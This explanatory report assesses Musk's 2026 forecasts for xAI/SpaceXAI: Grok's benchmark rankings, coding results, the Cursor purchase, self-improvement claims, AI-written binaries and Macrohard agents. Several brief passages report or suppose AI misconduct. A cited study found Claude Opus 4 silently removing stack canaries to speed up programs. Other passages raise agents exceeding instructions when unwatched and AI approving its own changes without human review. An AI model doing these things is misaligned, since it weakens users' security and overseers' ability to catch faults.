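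Musk had told people to expect "something special" from Grok 4.7, which he said would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models". SpaceXAI released it on 21 September, almost six weeks after Grok 4.6. Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, reports that, by the company's own figures, it clearly beat Claude Fable 5.1 on tests of legal work and chip design, but that GPT-6 Astra did better on chip design. OpenAI's model was not yet on the index when Musk made the prediction. He may have been right about the models current in August, but by late September they were no longer the leading models.

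When Artificial Analysis published the new version of its index on 27 October, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50 points, 8 behind the leader, so no Grok model can have scored higher than 50. Six models led at least one of the nine component tests, and none was a Grok. The 8-point gap is not comparable with August's 2-point gap, because the new tests spread the scores out more. For example, the gap between GPT-6.1 Sol's scores at low and maximum effort doubled from 10 points to 20 in the new version. SpaceXAI's fall in the ranking is clearer, from second among companies in August, when it was roughly level with OpenAI, to fourth at best.

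For a while Grok also offered unusually good value. Running Grok 4.5 on one of the index's tasks cost $0.31 on average, against $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, and in August no model scored higher than Grok 4.6 at the same cost or less. SpaceXAI lost this advantage in about the same few weeks. By 4 September, the best combinations of score and cost all came from four other companies.

Grok 5 may change xAI's standing against its rivals again. According to CometAPI, a company that sells access to AI models, Musk has described a model with about 6 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), four times as many as Grok 4.5, and the latest target was to release it before the end of 2026. There was no sign of it by early December.

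Grok improved fastest after the co-founders had left, although losing experienced researchers would be expected to slow a lab. Some of that progress may have come from work they did before leaving, since a large model takes months to prepare and train. Grok 4.5 was also three times the size of its predecessor, and the company trained it with Cursor, which SpaceX bought. Money and computing power can evidently make up for lost staff, at least for a few months. It is less clear whether they can also supply the new ideas a company needs once it has caught up.

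### What speed costs in safety

Testing a model for dangerous behavior takes time, which looks like a loss to a company that judges itself by speed. The pressure to test less is greatest on a company that is behind, because each week of testing keeps its rivals ahead for another week.

Nobody in the transcript of the meeting mentions testing a model for safety before its release. One speaker says that Grok has become more truthful and less politically biased, and that the company is working on hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. The meeting was partly a recruiting event, so the omission doesn't prove that xAI did no such testing. But Musk's remark that the experts' verdict is "the only eval that really matters" is a bad sign. A biologist might find instructions for making a pathogen both correct and extremely useful, but safety testers have to judge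 whether the model should have answered at all.

Artificial Analysis did find that Grok became less reliable when it took its largest step forward. On a test of factual knowledge, Grok 4.5 answered 52% of the questions correctly, up from 35% for Grok 4.3. But its hallucination rate, the share of the remaining questions that a model answers wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know, rose from 25% to 54%. Out of all the questions, Grok 4.3 got about 16% wrong and Grok 4.5 about 26%, while the share it declined to answer fell from 49% to 22%. Artificial Analysis notes that larger models commonly know more and are also more confident, so haste need not be the reason. Still, Musk had told staff in February that Grok should give people answers they can count on.

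The summer Grok releases came five to six weeks apart. That leaves little time to test one model before work on the next takes priority, though a company can do some of the testing during training. Anthropic released new models almost as often, so frequent releases alone don't show that SpaceXAI was careless. But the company's history makes its haste more worrying. Grok produced sexualized images, and Devin Kim claims in his lawsuit that his supervisor rejected calls for safety mechanisms.

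Grok 4.7 is the best evidence that the company was paying more attention to safety by the autumn. It came with new safeguards, and Deutscher reports that the company says it set records on LatchBio and HackerBench, which test whether a model blocks malicious requests about biology and cybersecurity. Blocking such requests is important, and a company that cared only about speed would have little reason to work on it. But the results are the company's own, and they concern harmful requests from users. SpaceXAI also designed Grok 4.7 to split long tasks among several agents that check one another's work, and a high score for refusing requests does not show whether such agents stay within their instructions when nobody is watching.

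## Did Grok become the best coding model within three months?

Grok did not become the best coding model within three months of the meeting. On 10 May 2026, xAI's newest model was well behind the best coding models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and xAI had not yet launched its first coding agent. Grok came close to the leaders in July, but there is no sign that it had taken first place in coding by December.

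### The promise

Just after predicting that AI would soon make source code unnecessary, Musk said that he expected xAI's coding model to be "state-of-the-art in two to three months", according to *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*. That set a deadline of about 10 May. A few minutes later, he said that Imagine had gone from almost nothing to first place in six months, and added, "We're going to do the same thing with coding." If he meant at the same pace, xAI had until about 10 August.

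Musk probably meant first place, although companies sometimes call a model state-of-the-art when it is only among the best. He compared coding with a product he called number one, and one of the coding speakers had just promised "the best coding model".

The coding team's first speaker, probably Manuel Kroiss, said he had long been skeptical of coding models, but that they had recently begun to write decent code, which engineers still had to review. He said his team now ran Grok for hours at a time to check that complicated changes to xAI's training system would work in production. He said the current Grok coding model was training the next one, and he talked of engineers becoming ten times as productive. He gave no measurements, and nothing he described shows how Grok compared with Claude.

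### How to measure a coding model

Many coding benchmarks use faults in real software. In SWE-bench Pro, a model receives a project's source code and a description of a problem, and has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. This is close to what programmers do, but code can pass the tests and still be so messy that the project's owners would reject it. The tests can also be wrong. Latent Space (2026), a newsletter for AI engineers, reported in July that OpenAI's evaluation team considered SWE-bench Pro saturated or fatally flawed.

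Terminal-Bench has longer tasks, which a model carries out by running commands in a computer's terminal. The model has to detect when a command fails and try something else. But each task has a clear goal that a program can check, whereas a programmer often has to work out what a customer wants.

Other rankings ask people which of two models' answers they prefer, without telling them which model wrote which. The results feed into an Elo score, as in chess. A model that trails another by *d* points should win 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of their contests. These rankings can capture qualities that automatic tests miss, such as whether a web page looks good, but users can easily overlook a security hole.

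Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and returns their results. On DeepSWE, another software engineering test, Grok 4.5 scored 62% in its maker's own harness and 53% in a neutral one, according to *Model Drop* in the newsletter handyai. That nine-point difference is larger than many gaps between rival models.

### The scores in May

At the deadline, xAI's newest model was Grok 4.3, released on 30 April. Codersera's *Grok 4.3* (2026), a guide on the company's blog, put it more than ten percentage points behind Claude Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro. Codersera also noted that xAI had not published a score on SWE-bench Verified, an older test of the same kind, and took this as a bad sign.

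At the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led Terminal-Bench 2.0 with 82.7%, as *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reported. Four weeks after the deadline, it also led the Coding Index, which combines several coding tests, with 59.1 points. MEO Advisors' *AA Coding Index* (2026) lists no Grok model among the first 13, the last of which scored 45.6. Unless the ranking omitted Grok 4.3, that model was at least 13 points behind GPT-5.5.

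Grok 4.3 was a large improvement on its predecessor in agentic work, in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Artificial Analysis measured a gain of 321 Elo points on GDPval-AA, a test of professional tasks. But Grok 4.3 still trailed GPT-5.5 by 276 points, so by the formula above it would win only about 17% of their contests. Although the test covers much more than coding, the results suggest that xAI was improving quickly but was still far behind.

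Some of xAI's own staff were still using Claude for coding in spring 2026.

xAI's first coding agent, Grok Build, came out on 14 May, four days after the deadline. Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Unveils First Coding Agent in Bid to Rival Anthropic* (2026) described it as an attempt to catch up with Claude. According to Engadget's *xAI introduces its coding agent called Grok Build*, the agent was an early test version that at first only subscribers paying $300 a month could use.

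### Close, but not first

Grok 4.5, released on 8 July, was a far stronger coding model. The table compares it with its main rivals at the time. The DeepSWE figures come from SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) and are from runs in each company's own harness. The other figures come from handyai, which gives no SWE-bench Pro score for GPT-5.5.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
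|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 83.3% | 83.4% | 78.9% | 84.3% |
| DeepSWE 1.0 | 62.0% | 64.3% | 55.8% | 66.1% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 64.7% | – | 69.2% | 80.4% |

Grok trailed the leader by one point on Terminal-Bench, a gap too small to mean much, and by almost 16 points on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI has expressed doubts about SWE-bench Pro, so the exact figure may be unreliable, but Claude Fable 5 was ahead on all three tests.

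Artificial Analysis also publishes a Coding Agent Index, which scores a model together with its harness. According to the newsletter roo, Grok 4.5 scored 76 points, level with GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex but below Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. The software engineer Osmani tried the model and thought it suited fast, cheap work where mistakes matter less. He wanted to see more published about its safety before trusting it further.

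So by July Grok was state of the art in the loose sense, about two months late. It also missed the more generous August deadline for first place. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, and Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it second to Claude Opus 5 on a newer version of GDPval-AA. But Forkast, a news site, judged it weaker at basic coding than at some agentic tasks.

By September, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 shared first place on the Coding Agent Index. No Grok model led any of the coding tests in October's Intelligence Index.

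### Buying Cursor

xAI had started looking for outside help only a month after the meeting, when it hired two people from Cursor, the maker of AI coding tools. In April SpaceX agreed a partnership with Cursor that included an option to buy the whole company for $60 billion. That was about twice the $29.3 billion at which investors had valued Cursor in November 2025, a figure given by Quiroz-Gutierrez. SpaceX said it was taking up the option shortly after listing its shares in June, as Constellation Research's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5* (2026) reported, and completed the purchase on 14 August.

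Cursor had a popular product and engineers who knew how programmers use AI, and SpaceX had the computing power that Cursor lacked. When it announced the sale, Cursor (2026) said it would have access to the world's largest fleet of AI chips and could offer customers better models at lower cost. It described Grok 4.6 as an early look at what the two companies could build together.

Musk was less upbeat in a video meeting with Cursor's staff on the day the sale closed. He told them that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he wasn't used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Pearl (2026) notes in *Not ‘Used to Losing’* that The Information relied on five anonymous insiders. They also said that Musk praised Anthropic and contrasted the AI unit with Tesla and SpaceX, which he called dominant.

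Musk was gloomy even though Grok 4.6 had come within two points of the top of the Intelligence Index two days earlier. A high score does not bring customers by itself, and he had just spent $60 billion on a company that had them. He may also have wanted to give his new employees a sense of urgency. Six months after telling xAI's staff that no one was even close to matching their speed, he was telling Cursor's staff that they had to help him catch up.

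Musk also reportedly argued that because AI would become too advanced for humanity to control, SpaceX needed to build it before other companies did. As reported, this argument is weak. If nobody can control such a system, SpaceX can't either, and building it first would only bring the danger sooner. The argument is stronger if Musk meant that the first builder could still influence the system's values. That would be a reason to train it very carefully, which is hard to do while rushing to finish first.

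### What the purchase achieved

The partnership probably improved Grok's coding a good deal. Grok 4.5, the first model from the partnership, closed most of the gap that existed in May, though its larger size would have helped anyway. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 both came out before the sale closed, so SpaceX got these gains from the partnership. Owning Cursor added its customers and the certainty that no rival could buy the company.

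Owning Cursor also caused a problem. Programmers used it with models from several companies, and two weeks after the sale closed, OpenAI said it would stop supplying its own. It set a cutoff date of 12 November and cited earlier contract disputes with Musk's companies. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived, and on 2 December the two sides announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* that the agreement includes stronger protections around the use of OpenAI's models and their output. OpenAI has an interest in such terms because a rival could use the output to train its own models.

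Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that SpaceX renamed Cursor Grok Build at the end of November but kept the harness that had made it popular. Between April and late August, 45 employees had left Cursor, but it had hired more people than it lost.

In early December, SpaceX owned a leading coding tool that offered OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family alongside Grok. Tools like this normally sell rivals' models, but OpenAI's models would have mattered much less to SpaceX if Grok had been clearly better at coding.

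### Is Grok improving itself?

The coding speaker's most ambitious claim in February was that xAI was on a path to recursive self-improvement and already in "exponential takeoff". His example was hours of automated testing, which is better evidence of AI speeding up engineers' work than of recursive self-improvement or takeoff.

AI can make engineers much faster without speeding up the whole company nearly as much. Suppose writing and testing code takes 40% of the time needed to develop a new model, and AI makes this part ten times as fast. Development then takes 60% + 4% = 64% of the original time, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast. People still have to decide what to try, and training runs still take weeks.

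A self-sustaining loop also requires each gain to lead to another at least as large. If a better model sped up research by 10% and each gain led to another half as large, the gains would be 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, which add up to only 20%. The speaker's "exponential takeoff" implies that the gains don't shrink like this, but nobody at the meeting offered evidence for that.

There is better evidence that one Grok model helped to train another. According to SiliconANGLE, Grok 4.5 helped with Grok 4.6's supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample prompts with prepared answers, mainly in science and programming. Grok 4.6 also learned from an AI-generated dataset meant to improve its reasoning. These are contributions by AI to AI research, but SpaceXAI's engineers also trained the model for longer and gave it new engineering data. The public evidence doesn't show how much of the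 improvement came from Grok 4.5, or whether Grok 4.6 contributed more to its successor.

If the loop were already strong, new models would probably arrive faster or improve by more each time. But over the summer, the interval between Grok releases grew slightly, from 35 days to 40. Two intervals are weak evidence, but they show no acceleration. xAI's engineers also used Claude in the spring, so part of their extra speed came from Anthropic's progress rather than Grok's.

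Checking the work may be the main limit on how fast the loop runs. Smith (2026), in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, argues that verification is becoming the biggest bottleneck in software development, now that several agents can work in parallel. The same probably applies to training systems, where a subtle mistake could affect every later model. A company could speed up the loop by letting AI approve its own changes, but people would then lose their best chance to notice that something had gone wrong.

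The Decoder's *Half of xAI's co-founders have now left Elon Musk's AI startup* (2026) reported that Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who oversaw research, predicted on leaving that self-improvement loops would "likely go live" within twelve months. He apparently thought they were not yet running, though his former colleague said the same day that xAI's model was training its successor. The forecast runs until February 2027. It came true by August at the latest if a loop only requires one model to help train the next, but nothing SpaceXAI had published by early December shows self-sustaining gains, which a stricter definition would require.

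## Will AI write machine code directly by the end of 2026?

AI will almost certainly not write machine code directly as a general practice by the end of 2026. By early December, the best language models could change very small programs by editing their bits, and a specially trained model had made short programs run faster than a leading compiler could. But people and AI systems still wrote software as source code, and there was no sign that this would change by 31 December.

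### What Musk predicted

A member of the coding team had just told engineers who write compilers to think about "whether it's still worth it". Musk agreed. In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he said that "maybe even by the end of this year" people would no longer bother with coding, because "the AI just creates the binary directly". He added that AI can create a "much more efficient binary" than any compiler. People would ask for an optimized binary for a particular outcome, without the intermediate step of coding, "probably by the end of this year".

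Musk went from "maybe" to "probably" within a few sentences, and he didn't hedge his claim about efficiency. *Why “Skip the Code, Ship the Binary” Is a Category Error*, in the newsletter engrlog, quotes the forecast without the "maybe", which makes Musk sound more certain than he was.

The forecast combines three claims that could come true separately. The first is that AI can produce a working binary by itself, and the second is that this binary runs more efficiently than anything a compiler produces. The third and boldest is that people will therefore stop using source code.

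### What a compiler does

Early programmers wrote machine instructions by hand. In 1952 Grace Hopper built a program that translated mathematical symbols into those instructions, which cut a month of work to five minutes, according to the newsletter engrlog. Engrlog accuses Musk of proposing to undo everything that followed. That is a little unfair, since Musk wants AI, not people, to write the instructions.

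Take this function in the language C, which returns the square of a whole number:

`int f(int x) { return x * x; }`

A modern compiler turns it into machine code in roughly four steps:

1. It splits the text into names and symbols and builds a tree that shows how they fit together. Here the tree is a multiplication with x on both sides.
2. It checks that the program makes sense. Every name needs a declaration, so a programmer who typed x * y by mistake would get an error, because there is no y.
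3. It rewrites the program in an intermediate form that suits any processor, then improves it, for instance by dropping calculations whose results the program never uses. There is nothing to improve in x * x.
4. It translates the intermediate form for one kind of processor. *Large Processor Chip Model* (2025) lists the phases of this step in LLVM, a widely used set of compiler tools: choosing instructions, assigning values to registers (the processor's small, fast storage slots), putting the instructions in order, and writing out the code.

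On a 64-bit Intel or AMD processor running Linux, the result is six bytes. The table shows them in hexadecimal, which writes each eight-bit byte as two characters.

| Bytes | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0F AF FF | imul edi, edi | Multiplies the register EDI, which holds x, by itself |
| 89 F8 | mov eax, edi | Copies the result to the register EAX, where the caller expects it |
| C3 | ret | Returns to the caller |

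Suppose one bit is wrong, so the third byte is FE instead of FF. In binary, FF is 11 111 111. The first two bits mean that both numbers are in registers, and each group of three identifies a register, with 111 standing for EDI. FE is 11 111 110, and 110 stands for ESI, so the processor multiplies x by whatever ESI contains.

ESI would hold a second argument, but this function has only one, so ESI contains a value left over from earlier work. If that value is 7, f(5) returns 35 instead of 25. If it is 5, the answer is right, and a test could miss the fault. There is no error message, because the altered bytes are a valid program. The nearest equivalent in C is writing x * y by mistake, which the compiler would have caught in its second step.

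### Can AI write the bytes itself?

At least one model can make small changes to machine code very reliably. In *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave six language models 100 programs for ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. Each program was a file of about 1,500 bytes, written out as zeros and ones, and came with a short request, such as to change a threshold from 56 to 84 or to add a guard against division by zero.

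In each run, a model had one attempt and no tools. It replied with replacements for particular bytes, and hidden tests then ran the edited file. In half the runs, the prompt also included a disassembly, which lists the same bytes as named instructions. Chacón Sartori also varied how much of the source code the models saw, from none to the exact change. The table shows how many of its 500 runs each model solved with and without the disassembly.

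| Model | Bits only | With disassembly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 491 | 498 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 238 | 490 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89 | 190 |
| Qwen3-235B | 69 | 112 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 47 | 142 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 25 | 90 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 94 of 100 tasks even when given only the bits and no information about the source. The study did not include Grok, so it doesn't show whether Musk's model could do the same.

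Claude's few failures look a lot like the FE example. In 10 of the 11, its edit differed by one bit from what the compiler would have produced. Eight came from the same kind of task, which was to change a program that rejected numbers above a limit, such as 65, so that it also rejected numbers below another, such as 16.

A compiler does this by subtracting 16 and checking whether the result is more than 49, treating the result as a number that can't be negative. For an input of 10, the subtraction gives −6, which the processor reads as more than four billion, so the program rejects the input. Claude copied the subtraction but kept the ordinary comparison from the original program. Since −6 is not more than 49, Claude's program accepted the 10.

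Retrying did not reliably help. Claude tried each version of this task six times and succeeded in 17 of 60 attempts. The other 43 all had the same wrong comparison. With the disassembly, it solved them all.

These were edits to programs that a compiler had already built, and each changed only one line of the source. They were also easier than they would have been on an Intel or AMD processor. ARM instructions of this type are all four bytes long, whereas Intel's vary in length, so a new one can shift everything after it. In 34 of the 35 tasks that needed new logic, part of the new code fitted into empty space the compiler had left after the function.

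Research on producing whole programs is less encouraging, though older. *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler* (2025) had models translate source code into assembly, the readable form of machine instructions. They could do it in principle, but their average success rate was low. Larger models and models that reason step by step did better. A survey, *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), called this kind of compilation "still preliminary" because it had not outperformed existing compilers.

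Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so those results probably understate what the best ones could do in December. But the claim that AI can produce a binary by itself had come true only for small edits, and the published evidence is far from showing it for whole programs of a useful size.

### Can AI beat a compiler?

Musk had good reason to think AI could improve on compilers. A compiler applies general rules and has to finish quickly, so it can't examine every program that would do the same job. Researchers have long built superoptimizers, which search for a faster equivalent of a given program. But the earlier ones worked mainly on very short code without loops, and the programs in their standard test sets had at most 15 lines.

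In *SuperCoder*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) tested language models on longer programs. They collected 8,072 C programs from programming contests and compiled each with gcc, a leading compiler, at its highest standard optimization level. The models had to make the resulting assembly code faster. Of 23 existing models, Claude Opus 4 did best, with an average speedup of 1.43 times, but only 51.5% of its programs passed all their tests, compared with 6% of GPT-5's.

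The team then trained a small open model by reinforcement learning. The model received a reward equal to a program's speedup if the program passed every test, and no reward otherwise. The trained model, SuperCoder, got 95.0% of programs right and made them 1.46 times as fast on average. When it wrote eight versions of each program and the researchers kept the fastest correct one, the average speedup rose to 1.93 times.

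These are impressive gains over a product that engineers have refined for decades. But whenever a model's version was wrong or slower, the researchers counted the compiler's version instead, as a speedup of 1, so the model could never score worse than the compiler. This is a fair measure of the method's value, since anyone using it could also fall back on the compiler's version. When Wei and colleagues gave SuperCoder only the C source, without the compiler's output, nothing it produced would compile. They concluded that language models "cannot replace compilers themselves", at least for now.

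One of their examples shows where the extra speed can come from. gcc had compiled a loop that counts the ones in a binary number by checking each bit in turn. Claude Opus 4 replaced the loop with popcnt, a single instruction that does the whole count. By default, gcc produces code that runs on all 64-bit Intel and AMD processors, and the earliest of these lack popcnt. An AI writing for one known machine doesn't need this compatibility, but neither does a programmer who tells gcc which processor to target.

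Other gains made the programs less secure. In about a quarter of the programs, Claude Opus 4 removed the stack canary, a value that the compiler places in memory and checks before a function returns to detect whether an attacker has overwritten the memory around it. Without the check, the program does less work, and ordinary tests don't reveal that the check is missing. A user who asks only for the fastest binary may lose this kind of protection without knowing it.

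So AI had beaten a very good compiler on short programs by starting from that compiler's output. This supports part of Musk's claim about efficiency, but he was talking about AI that doesn't use a compiler at all.

AI could also improve compilers. *The New Compiler Stack* describes a model that drafted over 60% of the functions in LLVM's processor-specific part, although fully automatic compiler writing was still far off. Unlike a faster binary, which benefits one program on one kind of machine, an improvement to a compiler benefits every program compiled with it.

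### Why source code is still useful

Source code is much shorter than machine code. The contest programs in Wei and colleagues' collection average 22 lines of C and 130 lines of assembly, about six times as many. If an AI gets each line right 99.99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 37% chance (0.9999^10,000) of writing 10,000 lines of assembly without a mistake, and about an 85% chance of writing source code a sixth as long without one. In practice an AI can test and correct its work, but it has less to correct in source code, and the compiler finds some of the mistakes.

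A model can also read only a limited number of tokens, or pieces of text, at once. In hexadecimal, the 1,500-byte programs took up almost 4,000 tokens, including the request. At that rate, a ten-megabyte application would need more than 20 million tokens.

Different processors need different binaries. On an ARM chip, x * x takes eight bytes, which have nothing in common with the six above. Even on the same Intel processor, Windows passes the number in a different register from Linux, so two of the bytes change. Companies now compile the same source code for every kind of machine they support. Without source code, an AI would have to write and test each version separately, then make every later change in each one.

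A request in English leaves a lot open, which matters if, as Musk might argue, the request replaces the source code and the AI can write a new binary from it whenever one is needed. In the range-check tasks, Chacón Sartori got both correct and incorrect programs from the same words for eight of the ten combinations of task and prompt. A compiler given the same source and settings normally produces the same result every time.

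People also need source code to find faults and review changes. A programmer investigating a crash can read the source line by line, using names that explain what each value is for. A finished binary usually lacks most of those names. Review is especially important for software written by an AI, because a reviewer may need to look for things the AI did deliberately as well as mistakes, and few people could spot either in millions of bytes of machine code.

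Finally, skipping the compiler saves very little. Compiling a small program costs next to nothing, whereas each successful edit by Claude Opus 5.5 cost about 5.5 cents. Compilers contain bugs, but they can be made extremely reliable. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) cites CompCert, a realistic C compiler that researchers proved correct two decades ago.

### Could proofs replace human reading?

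The best reply to the worry about review is that nobody needs to read a program if a computer can check a proof that it is correct. Kleppmann (2025) made this argument in *Prediction* two months before the meeting, saying he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. If the model produces nonsense, the small, trustworthy program that checks the proof rejects any invalid step.

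By the autumn of 2026, Claude had proved security properties of the compiled machine code of 123 open-source libraries, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs start from existing tests, which feed a library large numbers of unusual inputs, and show that the program will not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 megabytes. The proofs also assume that a model of the processor and of Linux is accurate.

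The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the proof for a binary with 18,000 instructions took about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed.

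Proving things about the binary instead of the source removes the need to trust the compiler. Leip (2026) gives this as one reason for working on the binary in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, and says the method can also cover optimized machine code that someone has written directly, which Musk's forecast would require. The first result from Leip's team covers a complete Linux program for Intel and AMD processors.

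But a proof only shows that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of what it should do. The faulty squaring function, with FE in place of FF, never crashes and never touches memory it shouldn't, so it would pass the kind of proof Claude produced for the 123 libraries. Only a specification that requires f(x) to equal x² would rule out the error.

Even that specification is incomplete. The square of 46,341 is too large for the 32-bit number that the function returns, so someone has to decide what the function should do in that case. Larger programs involve thousands of such decisions, and many of the rules they should follow have never been written down. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that violations of unwritten rules rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

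Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that specification has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They work for a company that sells help with specification, but others enthusiastic about the technology have similar reservations. Keles (2026) says in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that AI has made such proofs mainstream, but warns that systems with proofs can still have bugs.

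In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe how Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove that the machine code of the messaging app Signal's main library meets important security guarantees, for example that someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof. The result depends on about 26,000 other lines, which state the guarantees and describe how the processor behaves. People have to trust these lines, so they would still have to read them.

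Reading 26,000 lines is far easier than reading 6.5 million, but those lines are also formal text, and an expert has to get them exactly right. If proofs replace source code review, people will probably read specifications instead, and a complete specification can be almost as hard to write as the program. Proofs therefore make AI-written binaries safer to use, but they don't make Musk's timetable much more likely. The programs in the Anthropic and Signal projects were also compiled from source code.

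### From finished programs back to source

AI has made faster progress in the opposite direction, decompilation, which means rebuilding a program's source code from its binary. Hobbyists decompile old video games to modify them or run them on new machines. In the strictest version, matching decompilation, the new source has to compile to exactly the same bytes as the original. A computer can check every attempt, which suits an AI that can keep trying.

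Volunteer teams used to need years to reverse engineer a game of moderate size. On 15 October, decomp.dev, a website that tracked their progress, announced that it was closing because of AI. The site's administrator said that AI had "broken" the community side of the work (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). Models such as GPT-6 Astra were much better at following complex directions and at writing natural-looking code. People with an AI subscription were taking over half-finished projects and rushing out versions that barely worked. Three weeks later, McClure (2026) reported in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some other groups had given up too.

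This success is good evidence that AI can understand machine code, which is necessary for writing it well. An AI could also help with review by reconstructing readable source for a binary that another AI had written, but that reconstruction would be harder to check. A matching decompilation is possible because a compiler produced the original bytes from some source. If an AI wrote the binary directly, with tricks that no compiler uses, there may be no source that compiles to the same bytes, and reviewers would need another way to confirm that the reconstruction was faithful.

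The hobbyists also show why people want source code. They already had working binaries, but they needed a version they could read in order to change a game.

### What AI was writing in December

AI wrote much of the code at the leading laboratories by December, and the available evidence suggests that it was source code rather than machine code. Tolmach and Klaus report that Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 analyze one of the company's software kits. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests, which are proposed changes to source code that other programmers can review before accepting.

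Models are good at source code partly because they have trained on so much of it. Wei and colleagues note that large, high-quality collections of assembly code are scarce. However, a compiler can turn any amount of source code into assembly for training, as the researchers did. A laboratory that wanted a model to write binaries could train one. SpaceXAI has more reason than anyone to try, but by early December there was no public sign that it was doing so.

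Musk's own spending is also evidence against his forecast. SpaceX bought Cursor, whose main product helps people and AI agents write source code, for $60 billion. That is a lot to pay for a tool that, according to his February forecast, would probably be unnecessary within months. But the deal had other attractions, so it doesn't prove that he had dropped the forecast.

The deadline was 31 December, so the forecast had not yet formally failed. It would come true only if programmers abandoned, in under four weeks, a way of working that even the most capable AI systems still used.

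## What was Macrohard meant to do, and what became of it?

xAI meant Macrohard to be an AI that could do any computer work a person can do, and planned to combine many such AIs into whole companies. Within five weeks of the meeting, xAI had reportedly paused the project. Musk recast it as a joint effort with Tesla, but by early December 2026 there was no sign that it was running a company or had reached customers under either of its names.

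### The plan

Toby Pohlen, the co-founder in charge of Macrohard, told staff that giving computers to humans had been a good idea, so xAI was doing the same for AI. In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he describes a "human emulator" that works in real time and can do anything on a computer that a human can. Some press reports quote him as saying "a computer" instead of "a human", which would make less sense.

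Musk's example was rocket engines "fully designed by AI". Engineers do much of this work on a screen, using programs that draw parts and simulate heat and gas flow, so an AI that could operate those programs could in principle do it too. But simulations leave things out, which engineers discover by firing real engines on a test stand. The AI would also need the results of such tests, and xAI's new owner, SpaceX, has years of them.

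A colleague of Pohlen's said the AI had to use a screen because, by his estimate, 80% to 95% of the world's software has a graphical interface. xAI's models could already work through typed commands, and the team used them every day. Once agents could also handle graphical interfaces, he said, Macrohard would "emulate a company where the output is digital".

Musk said this was why Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project. He argued that the most valuable companies produce digital output and don't make hardware, so AI should be able to emulate them completely, and that this would bring an "age of prosperity". He had also just promised that Macrohard and coding would both repeat Imagine's six-month rise to first place, which would have put Macrohard in the lead by about 10 August.

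### How an agent uses a computer

Suppose someone asks an agent to enter a $48 taxi receipt in a company's expenses program. A typical agent works in a loop:

1. Its software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model, together with the request and a record of the steps so far.
2. The model works out what is on the screen and chooses an action, such as clicking the point where it sees a "New claim" button.
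3. The software moves the pointer there and clicks.
4. The software takes another screenshot, and the model checks whether the form has opened. If it hasn't, the model tries something else.
5. The loop repeats until the claim is in, or until the agent gives up or asks for help.

An agent that works this way misses whatever happens between two screenshots, such as a warning that appears for only a second. It is also slow. If each step takes three seconds, 100 steps take five minutes. A single typed command can sometimes rename a thousand files, so an agent should use the mouse only when it has to.

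Each extra step is also another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and it never corrects them, then it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step it succeeds about 90% of the time, and at 95%, less than 1%.

Error correction raises the success rate considerably. If the agent corrects nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in a thousand leaves lasting damage, and the 99% agent completes the task about 90% of the time. If it corrects only half, it succeeds about 61% of the time. Both figures ignore the extra steps that repairs take. In practice, errors also tend to cluster. An agent may fail repeatedly in one unfamiliar program and work almost perfectly elsewhere, in which case it completes more tasks than the simple formula predicts.

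Some mistakes can't be repaired, though. An agent can correct a mistyped amount before it submits a form, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong account. A second agent could check the first, but it may make the same mistake if both run on the same model. Claude's edits to machine code, for example, repeatedly failed on the same wrong comparison.

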